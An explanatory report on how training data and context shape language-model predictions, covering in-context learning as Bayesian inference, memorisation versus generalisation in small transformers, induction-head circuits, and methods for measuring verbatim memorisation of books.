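# How training data and context shape what language models write, and how they generalise

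## How weights and context enter a language model's prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. What a model writes depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training on text and fixed while the model answers, and on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including the prompt. To tell whether a model copied a sentence, worked it out or took it from the question, researchers need to know how much the weights and the context each contributed. This is hard to determine when either could have produced the same words.

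### Predicting the next token

Researchers call the pieces tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At every step the network computes

p(next token | context; weights)

that is, the probability of each candidate token given the context, with the weights as they stand. To produce a reply, software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the network again. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 such steps. From the second step on, the context includes the model's own output, so an early slip stays there and bears on everything after it.

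Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention, which carries information from one place in the context to another. For each token, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes those tokens' internal representations in those proportions. The weights determine how the network scores the tokens. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us try its state-of-the-art NLP text generator* (2019), OpenAI researcher Alec Radford said that a model can learn, for example, to search the earlier text for names likely to follow the word "mister".

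Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the weights by making the model predict a huge body of existing text. The measure of error is the loss. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | tokens before i; weights)

With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. An optimisation procedure calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process with more text. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is always the next token.

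OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' average loss on code from the company's internal codebase, held out from training, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If those figures use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began with the model at 0.76, although the gain looks modest. The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, and nobody knows how low it can go.

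Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Part of it is more next-token prediction on example conversations, usually with the loss counted only on the assistant's side. The choice of which text counts toward the loss can affect the model's later performance. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of an intermediate training stage for software agents, one of which also trained the model to predict its tools' responses. After identical later training, the model from that version scored about 10 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

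The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the optimum of that penalised objective:

new p(answer | prompt) ∝ old p(answer | prompt) × exp(reward / β)

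where β sets the strength of the penalty and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Take two possible answers with old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a reward that multiplies the second by 20. The second now has a score of 2 against 0.9, or 69%. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero however large the reward. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum, but the formula makes plain how much post-training can inherit from pretraining.

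### Two routes from a text to an output

A given text can therefore affect an output either by having changed the weights during training or by being in the current context. After training, only the text's effect on the weights remains, whereas the model can attend to the individual tokens of a text in its context.

A language model is trained on far more text than it can take in as context. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, with a context window (the most text it can take in at once) of one million tokens. That is twelve million tokens of training text for every token of context. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates a million tokens to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Context windows have grown since 2020, when GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens.

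Users write only part of what fills the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that it also holds the developer's standing instructions, search results, uploaded documents, and the model's own reasoning and replies. Many chat products provide "memory" by saving a note after one conversation and inserting it at the start of the next, without changing the model's weights. Models do not use everything in the window equally well, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

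Weights and context are stored separately, but they interact when the model makes a prediction. The weights determine how any piece of context affects the output, and the ability to use a long context also comes from training. A middle stage of training for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, extended the context window from about 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, partly by shifting the data towards long documents. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that running a transformer block with some context is equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly altered weights in one of its layers. The stored weights do not change, but for that one computation the prompt acts like a small amount of training.

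*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) measures the effects of context and weights on the same scale, as the number of bits that a piece of data saves a model when it predicts the answers to new questions. Whether the data is in the context or has gone into the weights, the average saving is the information stored about the question, plus a general correction of the model's starting probabilities, minus a loss for stored information that the model fails to use. Even an irrelevant context can provide the general correction, so a higher score after adding text to a prompt does not by itself show that the text told the model anything about the question.

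An experimenter can isolate the effect of the context by varying the prompt while holding the weights fixed. Isolating the effect of training data requires changing what the model trained on and keeping the prompt the same. This is far more expensive, and outsiders can rarely do it with a commercial model.

### Learning from the context

In-context learning means doing a task better because of examples or information in the context, with no change to the weights. The term became widely used with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights. Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often of thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead specified each task in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions,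 GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with many, typically between 10 and 100. Researchers now use the term more broadly. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) includes learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt.

Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning a new task from those examples or recognising one it had already learned in training. They thought the answer lay on a spectrum and varied by task. In their view, translation must be learned in pretraining, whereas unscrambling words seemed more likely to be learned from the prompt. The scores alone cannot settle the question, because examples would improve them in either case.

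### Prediction as inference about a source

One way to make the idea of recognition exact is to imagine that every text has a latent source: an unobserved kind of author, document or task that produced it. A predictor that does not know the source can weigh the candidates by the evidence so far and average their predictions:

p(next | context) = Σ p(source | context) × p(next | source, context)

with the sum running over all sources. The first factor is how probable a source is given the text up to now. The second is what that source would write next.

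Suppose there are only two sources, a modern writer and a nineteenth-century one, and modern text outnumbers old text 99 to 1 in the training data. Before any evidence, the old source has probability 0.01. This starting probability is a prior. A language model's prior is what it would predict from its weights before the context supplies specific evidence. Suppose the context then includes three period words, each ten times more likely under the old source than under the modern one. If the words are independent given the source, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the old source by ten for each word.

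| Period words so far | Odds, old to modern | Probability of the old source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

The prediction changes with the odds. If "telegraph" has a 20% chance of being the next word under the old source and a 0.1% chance under the modern one, the mixture gives it 0.3% with no evidence and 18% after three period words. Those three words raise its probability about sixtyfold without changing the weights, because they change which part of the training data is relevant.

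This result depends heavily on the assumption that the words are independent. Period words tend to occur together, so a careful predictor gets less evidence from the second and third than from the first. If those two only double the odds each, the old source ends at 29% instead of 91%. The result also depends on the prior. A source with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the context contains, just as a reward cannot reinforce an answer that the starting model would never give.

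The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), with first interpreting in-context learning this way. In their account, the latent source is a "concept" that governs a whole document. Biographies, for instance, tend to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer early on that it is in a biography. When the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the same inference lets the model identify the link from name to nationality.

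The prompt is still an odd document, because no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more natural text for each join.

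The proof assumes a model that fits its pretraining distribution exactly. This is a reasonable ideal because averaging over sources by Bayes' rule gives the lowest expected loss of any predictor, so pretraining pushes models towards it. Fan lists the conditions for reaching this ideal, including a network flexible enough to represent it and training that finds the global minimum of the loss. The formula describes an ideal predictor, which a real model may or may not approximate. It doesn't specify a mechanism, and a network could match its predictions without containing anything like a list of sources.

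Xie and colleagues had already found gaps in their own experiments. They trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts, then tested them with prompts of up to 64 examples. The correct answer was always the most likely one under the prompt's concept, so a predictor that had identified the concept could score 100%. On the version with the smallest vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer scored 81% and a 16-layer one 85%, although their pretraining loss was the same. Reordering four examples shifted a smaller transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In Fan's idealised setting, a perfect predictor would ignore the order of examples because it carries no information. Other researchers have since directly compared transformers with exact predictors, using tasks simple enough for them to compute the right probabilities.

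### Memorisation and generalisation

In this report, verbatim memorisation means that a model's weights encode a specific training passage, so that the model gives that exact or nearly exact text an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a passage. A model may have memorised a passage that nobody has yet extracted.

Generalisation is doing well on cases that were not in the training sample. Its border with memorisation is blurred, and *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, uses a scale rather than a dividing line. Reciting a fact from the training data takes no generalisation, imitating a person's writing style takes some, and writing a new story takes a lot. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) classify the information a model holds by what it is about. They count information about the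 particular dataset as unintended memorisation and information about the process that generated the data as generalisation. A model that gives the right answer to a sum from its training data may have stored that line of text, or it may be able to add. Testing it on other sums of the same kind would show which.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes generalisation in supervised learning as how well a model does on the distribution its training sample came from, beyond the sample itself. How well the model does when the distribution changes is a separate problem. A claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete unless it states the training distribution.

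Xie and colleagues trained models on artificial text generated from five concepts. The models coped with new prompts generated from those concepts, but in-context learning failed on prompts generated from five others. Whether the models failed to generalise depends on what counts as the training distribution. If it is text from the original five concepts, the models generalised, and the failure concerns a different distribution. If it is the wider family of concepts that the experimenters could have chosen, the models failed to generalise within it, and five concepts were too few to learn from. Both descriptions are possible because the experimenters controlled every concept in the data. With a model trained on much of the web, it is often hard even to establish whether a given task was in the training data.

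## Small transformers trained on urns and Markov chains

A researcher who generates the training data can list every task in it and calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would answer. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) did this for three kinds of task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. For each kind, they drew D tasks at random from a broad distribution and trained a small transformer from scratch on sequences from those tasks alone. They varied D, the task diversity of the training data, from 4 to 4,096. They then tested each transformer on its training tasks and on new tasks from the broad distribution.

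In the simplest setting, each task is an urn that holds balls of several types in fixed proportions. A training sequence is a series of draws with replacement from one urn, and the model has to predict the next ball. Each urn's proportions are sampled uniformly from all possible proportions.

In the linear regression setting, each task is a hidden list of coefficients, w. The model receives inputs x with outputs y = w·x plus noise, and predicts the output for a new input. In the classification setting, each task is a single item, which is a random vector with a label of 0 or 1. The model receives a sequence of labelled items with noise added to each vector, then one of those items again with new noise and no label. It can find the label in the context or recall it from training.

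### The memorising and generalising predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the transformers with two ideal predictors. Both weigh possible sources by the evidence in the context, as in the Bayesian formula for latent sources, but they start from different priors. The memorising predictor, M, assumes that the present task is one of the D training tasks:

M(next | context) = Σ p(task | context) × p(next | task, context), summed over the D training tasks

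The generalising predictor, G, allows for every task that the broad distribution could produce:

G(next | context) = ∫ p(task | context) × p(next | task, context) d(task), over all possible tasks

"Memorising" here means memorising tasks. M stores urns and predicts well on runs of draws that never occurred in training, so it does not require memorising any sequence verbatim.

For urns with red and blue balls only, both predictors reduce to short formulas. Suppose the context contains r red and b blue draws, and training urn d has a proportion w_d of red balls. The likelihood of those draws from urn d is L_d = w_d^r × (1 − w_d)^b, and

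M(red) = Σ w_d L_d / Σ L_d

G(red) = (r + 1) / (r + b + 2)

G is simply the observed frequency after adding one imaginary ball of each colour.

If a training set has two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red, each red draw multiplies the odds of the 80% urn by four and each blue draw divides them by four. After 6 red and 4 blue draws, the odds are 4² = 16 to 1, so M predicts red with probability 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 0.76.

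| Draws so far | M predicts red | G predicts red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 red, 4 blue | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 red, 40 blue | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Sixty reds in a hundred draws is very unlikely from the 80% urn, at five standard deviations below the expected number. M still assigns almost all its probability to that urn, because its only alternative is the 20% urn, which fits even worse. More draws with the same share of reds increase that probability but don't move M's estimate any closer to 60%.

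If the urn is one of the two training urns, M is the best possible predictor and needs only a few draws to identify which one it is. On a new urn with 60% red balls, G does better, with an eventual loss of 0.67 per draw against 0.78 for M. Always answering 50% would give 0.69, so M does worse on this urn than a predictor that ignores the draws. Xie and colleagues' models similarly failed on unfamiliar concepts.

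In regression, G is ridge regression, which fits coefficients to the examples while pulling them towards zero. M averages the D training lists of coefficients, weighting each list by how well it fits the examples. In classification, M compares the unlabelled item with every item from training, whereas G compares it only with the items in the context.

Real networks can come very close to either ideal. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one two-layer transformer on coins that came up heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. They tested both on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the model trained on just those two kinds of coin used 2.293 fewer bits than the other. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

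### When a transformer generalises, and when it stops

A transformer trained on a finite set of tasks could behave like M or like G. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far its predictions were from each and put the result on a scale from 0 (same as G) to 1 (same as M). They varied the task diversity and the length of training.

In all three settings, Wurgaft and colleagues found that, for a fixed length of training, models trained on few tasks behaved like M and models trained on many behaved like G. The behaviour changed over a narrow range of D (the number of training tasks), known as the task-diversity threshold. Raventós and colleagues had already made this effect widely known with linear regression.

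When Wurgaft and colleagues instead held D at a middling value and kept training, the model first behaved like G and later moved towards M. It lost its ability to handle new tasks although the training data had not changed. They demonstrated this effect, called transient generalisation, with 256 urns, 64 regression tasks and 512 labelled items. Testing models like these on unseen tasks can therefore give different results at different points in training.

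M almost always has a lower loss than G on the training tasks. Since training reduces this loss, it is not obvious why a network should reach G at all, let alone before M.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues' explanation is that M fits the training data better but takes more information to specify. G needs only a rule for counting balls, whereas M needs the proportions of every training urn. They assume that networks favour simple solutions at first and adopt complex ones only as evidence for them builds up. They express the balance as the logarithm of the odds of M against G:

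η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK^β

The model's prediction is then a weighted average of the two predictors, σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G. The function σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)) turns the log odds η into a weight between 0 and 1.

In the first term, ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's, which measures how much better M fits the data. N is the number of training steps. An ideal Bayesian learner would gather evidence in proportion to N, but neural networks learn less from each example. The gap between their loss and its final level typically shrinks as about A/N^α. Adding up this gap over training gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), which the formula uses as the effective amount of evidence, scaled by the constant γ.

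The second term is the penalty for M's extra complexity. K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compressors and used the size of the smallest file. M's file grows with D because it contains all the training tasks. The exponent β sets how heavily the network penalises complexity. ΔK^β is the difference between the two predictors' complexities, each raised to the power β, multiplied by log 2.

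Some invented values show how the formula produces transient generalisation. Let α be 0.5, γΔL be 0.05 and the complexity term be 10.

| Training steps | First term | η | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

If the complexity term doubles, the halfway point moves from 40,000 steps to 160,000. If ΔL also halves, it moves to 640,000. Greater task diversity raises the complexity term, because M needs a longer list, and lowers ΔL, because a large collection of training urns resembles the full range of possible urns. The time for which a model generalises therefore grows faster than D. When D is high enough, training ends long before M becomes dominant, so there appears to be a threshold in D.

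Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using the transformer's predictions at 80% of the combinations of N and D and keeping the other 20% for testing. Across many versions of the experiment with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformer's regression predictions (R² = 0.97). The rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and agreement in classification was 0.92.

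These are very good fits for three parameters, but much of their accuracy comes from M and G, which are calculated exactly and have nothing to fit. When a network's behaviour lies between the two, η only has to give its position. The fit leaves out the earliest part of training, when the network resembles neither predictor, and covers only sequences from the training tasks. How well the formula predicts a model's answers on unseen tasks remains to be tested.

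Predicting the timing of transient generalisation is a harder test of the formula. To check its predictions at high diversity, Wurgaft and colleagues trained models on 256 urns for 2 million steps and on 512 urns for 10 million. The time until M took over grew faster than D, as predicted, but at the highest diversities the models moved towards M more slowly than the formula implied. The researchers attributed this to their schedule for lowering the learning rate.

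Wider networks kept behaving like M up to higher task diversities. The fitted β also fell as width grew, which means wider networks penalised complexity less. If that trend continued, a larger model would need more varied training data before it generalised in this way.

### Competition between learning speeds

The formula for η describes a balance but not what produces it in the network. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studied a similar classification task in a one-layer transformer. Its attention layer can copy the label of a matching item in the context, while its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, can store the labels of the training items. The threshold between memorization and generalization was about 10,000 items.

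Nguyen and Reddy's analysis suggests that having more items helps the network learn copying because it slows memorisation, not because the network runs out of room to store labels. The feed-forward layers and the attention layer learn largely independently, and their contributions to the answer add together. As the feed-forward layers memorise labels, they reduce the error that drives the attention layer to learn copying. If memorisation finishes first, copying never develops. When copying does develop, it appears abruptly.

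Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up either memorising or generalising, with little in between. The formula for η does not explain this split, because it gives a single answer for each combination of N and D. Nguyen and Reddy's account explains it, because small differences in the starting weights greatly change how long copying takes to appear.

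Their explanation of why generalisation fades is also different. In their task, the context always contained a matching item, so the model could succeed by copying alone. They saw copying fade only when they penalised large weights more heavily in the attention layer than in the feed-forward layers. Once the model could also solve the task using memorised labels, that penalty gradually removed the copying.

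### Inside the network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how a network carries out each strategy. They used Markov chains, sources in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The transformer had two layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and trained on sequences from a fixed set of K chains. (K here is the number of chains, not complexity.)

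Depending on K and the length of training, the network was in one of four phases.

| Phase | What the network does with the context |
|---|---|
| G1 | Counts how often each state has occurred and predicts in proportion |
| G2 | Counts which states have followed the current state and predicts in proportion |
| M1 | Uses the frequencies of single states to identify a training chain, then applies that chain's stored table |
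| M2 | Uses pairs of neighbouring states to identify a training chain, then applies its stored table |

Every network began in G1. Networks trained on few chains moved to M1 and then gradually to M2. Those trained on many switched abruptly from G1 to G2. Over an intermediate range, networks reached G2 and later drifted into M2, another case of transient generalisation.

To find the circuit behind each phase, Gibson and colleagues disabled the network's internal connections one at a time, replacing the signal along each with its average value, and measured how much the predictions changed. The circuit for G2 is an induction head, a mechanism that researchers first identified in large language models. Suppose that the sequence so far is

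C A B D A B C A D B A

and the network has to predict what follows the final A.

1. At every position, the first attention layer looks at the position just before and copies its state. Each position now holds two pieces of information, its own state and the one that preceded it.
2. From the final A, the second attention layer searches for positions whose preceding state was A. It finds three, which hold B, B and D.
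3. It averages the states at those positions, and the output is B with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3.

The procedure uses nothing about any particular chain, so it works on chains that the network has never met.

Neither half of an induction head is much use without the other, so it is surprising that training produces both. Gibson and colleagues showed that small statistical effects push each half in the right direction. In their random chains, for example, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the one before the current state, so training weakly pushes the first layer to attend one step back. The loss stays almost flat while these effects build up and then drops suddenly when the two halves begin to work together.

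M2 uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence into a single vector, instead of searching for matches. The last feed-forward block combines that vector with the current state and outputs the transition probabilities of the chain that the vector indicates.

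Gibson and colleagues tested this by taking the vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserting it while the network was processing a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. They also trained simple decoders to read the vector and found that it mainly encoded how probable each training chain was, rather than the transition frequencies in the sequence. In this case, the network did contain something like a list of weighted sources.

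Knowing what kind of circuit a network uses is not enough to predict whether it will generalise. In a simplified model, the same design of encoding, averaging and decoding also handled new chains, as long as the vector was large enough to hold a full transition table and the training data was diverse enough. With few training chains, the model identified stored chains instead, even when the vector was large enough.

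### Two thresholds with different causes

Gibson and colleagues distinguish two values of K. One of them, K1*, is about 94 chains in their set-up. Below K1*, the network goes from G1 to memorising without forming an induction head. Above it, the induction head forms first.

Like the threshold in Nguyen and Reddy's task, the number of tasks needed for generalisation (K1*) depends on which circuit learns faster as well as on the data. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by slowing the induction head's learning without altering the network's design, which roughly doubled K1*. Speeding up memorisation, by labelling each sequence with the chain it came from, raised K1* about tenfold.

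The upper threshold, K2*, is about 7,000 chains and appears to be set by the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the network eventually switches from the induction head to the memorised tables. Above K2*, it cannot store and retrieve the tables well enough to gain by switching, so it should keep generalising however long it is trained. The main limit seems to be how well the last feed-forward block can turn a vector into the right table. In the simplified model, removing one layer from this block cut the threshold to a tenth of its value.

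The evidence for K2* is less direct than for K1*. Gibson and colleagues measured how long generalisation lasted at lower values of K and extrapolated to the value at which that time would become infinite. Extrapolating the share of chains the network memorised gave an estimate nearer 5,000.

The formula for η, by contrast, contains no limit on capacity, so it implies that enough training will eventually favour M as long as M has any advantage in loss. In Wurgaft and colleagues' runs, even models with very diverse training data drifted slowly towards M. We can't tell from these experiments whether that drift would never finish or would just take longer than anyone could practically train.

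### The limits of the generalising predictor

G also assumes something about where tasks come from, which limits it. Feder and Urbanke studied these limits by drawing a new source for every training sequence, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise. The best a transformer could do was learn what all the sources had in common. They worked out what the exact Bayesian predictor would predict in several unusual situations and checked whether trained transformers did the same.

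In one experiment, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of states from two independent eight-state chains. A predictor that uses this structure can learn two small tables from the context instead of one large one. Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the token labels, so that the pairs no longer followed independent chains. The exact predictor was still built on the assumption that they did. For one group of sources, its calculated permanent loss was 2.24 bits per token compared with a predictor that was given the true source. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer was losing 2.31 bits per token and the exact predictor 2.30 on the same sequences. Even the long context did not correct the assumption that both had from training. G has the same problem with tasks outside its broad distribution as M has with urns outside its list.

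Another experiment tested what transformers predict after a token that appears for the first time, when the context holds no example of what follows it. In one family of sources, the same tokens tended to come next whatever the current token was. Transformers trained on that family used what they had seen elsewhere in the sequence, and in one condition their loss was 0.79 bits lower than that of a uniform guess. Transformers trained on a family without this shared tendency made an almost uniform prediction, and both approaches were optimal for the data the transformers were trained on.

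How closely a network matches the ideal predictor depends on its size and training. When Feder and Urbanke used a different pairing of states and tokens in every sequence, two-layer transformers barely discovered the pairs. After 1,024 tokens, their excess loss was 0.13 to 0.14 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040, close to the optimum of 0.038.

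*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) describes experiments by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra in which small transformers also came very close to exact Bayesian predictions. Wu cautions that these results concern how a trained network responds to its context, and do not show that training itself is Bayesian updating of the weights. Wurgaft and colleagues do model training as a kind of Bayesian updating, and their evidence for this is how well their formula fits.

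### In-context learning as gradient descent

A rival account is that a transformer performs gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model's weights step by step to lower the loss. On this account, the transformer's own weights stay fixed, but its layers compute what a small model would predict after being trained this way on the examples. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, credit Akyürek and colleagues with a mathematical construction of transformers that can do this.

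Linear regression shows why it is possible. Take a model that predicts w·x, start with w = 0, and take one step of size λ to reduce the squared error on the examples in the context. The new coefficients are w = λ Σ y_i x_i, so the prediction for a new input is

prediction = λ Σ y_i (x_i · x_new)

This is a simple form of attention. It scores each example by how similar its input is to the new input, then adds up the examples' outputs, weighted by those scores. One attention layer can therefore perform one step, and a stack of layers can perform several.

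The two accounts often make nearly the same predictions. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression setting, G is ridge regression, and gradient descent stopped after a suitable number of steps gives similar answers. If the inputs are the states of a Markov chain and the outputs are the states that follow them, the formula above counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, and the induction head computes the same counts and turns them into proportions. The Bayesian account describes the answer an ideal predictor would give under a given prior, while gradient descent is a procedure that may or may not produce that answer.

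The accounts do differ when the training data contained only a few tasks. Suppose the context gives two examples of a line through the origin, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the noise has variance 1.

| Method | Slope |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero, λ = 0.1 | 1.00, 1.50, 1.75, … approaching 2 |
| G, with a standard normal prior on slopes | 1.67 |
| M, trained only on slopes of −1 and 3 | 3.00 |

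Gradient descent from zero never reaches 3, because 3 comes from the training data and not from the prompt. Yet transformers trained with low task diversity behave like M, and Gibson and colleagues found the circuit that retrieves stored tasks. This counts against plain gradient descent as a complete account of in-context learning. Its defenders could argue that the weights supply a different starting point or change the steps, but a procedure that always ends at one of a stored list of slopes is just another way of computing M.

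### From small transformers to language models

Nobody can write down M or G for a model trained on the web, because there is no list of its tasks and no known distribution they came from. It isn't clear what would count as one task. The networks in these experiments are also tiny. Feder and Urbanke's largest had 26 million weights. Wurgaft and colleagues say two predictors explain most of the behaviour in their settings, but language may allow many more.

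Wurgaft and colleagues also made all their training tasks equally common, but in ordinary text some subjects are much more common than others. Chan and colleagues analysed a model that can choose, for each input, between an answer stored in its weights and one taken from the context. The stored answer becomes more accurate as the model trains on more examples of that input, while misleading labels in the context limit how accurate the other answer can be. The model therefore uses its weights for common inputs and its context for rare ones, until it has seen enough examples of the rare ones to use its weights for those too. A large model may therefore have no single task-diversity threshold, and may have started memorising on one subject while still generalising on another. Chan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, to memorise certain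 data could weaken its in-context learning.

Another approach is to test whether language models satisfy conditions that any Bayesian predictor must meet. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the martingale property, which applies when the order of the observations carries no information. It requires a predictor's probabilities to stay the same, on average, when the predictor is given data sampled from them.

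G passes this test. After 6 red and 4 blue draws, it predicts red with probability 7/12. If it generates one more draw, the ball is red with probability 7/12, which raises the predicted probability of red to 8/13, and blue with probability 5/12, which lowers it to 7/13. The average is 7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12, the same as before the extra draw.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company could ask a language model to fill in the missing results and then estimate whether the drug works. Since the invented results add no information, the estimate should on average stay the same. In three experiments with artificial data, they found violations of this property among Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property could hold over short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. They concluded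 that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Networks trained specifically to imitate Bayesian prediction do better on this test, though not perfectly. *Position* (2025) reports that prior-fitted networks, which train on artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior, became slightly too certain over the first few invented observations and then met the condition.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and ask how much they worsen a model's predictions. They concentrate on another failure, sensitivity to the order of the examples, which Xie and colleagues had already seen in their small models. (Gradient descent that handled the examples one at a time could also be sensitive to order, so order effects do not count against every version of the gradient-descent account.)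 Chlon and colleagues prove that this sensitivity adds a measurable amount to the model's average loss.

Chlon and colleagues then measured the total gap between Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and the exact Bayesian predictor. After 256 random zeros and ones, the version with 7 billion weights lost 0.020 bits more per prediction than the Bayesian predictor, and the version with 14 billion lost 0.011 more. With four symbols instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022. The researchers had mixed a 1% uniform guess into the models' probabilities to avoid extreme losses, but that can account for at most a small part of these gaps. The models were also closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that uses only observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

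The two sets of results are compatible, because Chlon and colleagues measured single predictions from given data, whereas Falck and colleagues had models predict from their own output, where small errors can accumulate. The models also did worse on harder problems. When the smaller Qwen2.5 continued a series of number pairs related by a noisy line, its gap on the next digit was 0.39 bits after 25 pairs and 0.13 after 100. With two inputs instead of one, the gap was still 0.32 bits after 100 examples. All of these tests use artificial data, because nobody can calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for ordinary prose.

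## Books reproduced from a model's weights

Anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate the probability it gives to a particular passage. If the model has memorised the passage verbatim, this probability is unusually high. Books make good test material because they are long, their exact text is easy to check, and a book that came out after a model's training ended cannot have been in the training data.

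### How to measure verbatim memorisation

The standard test splits 100 tokens of training text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token target suffix. The model receives the prefix as context and generates a continuation. In greedy extraction, the most probable token is picked at every step, and the test succeeds if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

This gives only a yes or a no. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the model would produce the suffix if the software sampled each token according to its probability. The answer is a product of 50 factors:

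p(suffix | prefix) = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

Researchers can calculate this probability without generating any text, because one run of the network over all 100 tokens gives every factor in the product. The product shrinks quickly unless the model gives each token a probability close to 1.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Average attempts per exact copy |
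|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.00000000000009% | about 10¹⁵ |

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict threshold because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token, and most prose has many points where several different words would fit.

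Whether a passage counts can depend on the measure used. In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using an early 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model. The greedy continuation matched the novel except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, so the passage failed the greedy test. Yet the exact text had a probability of 14.3%, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts.

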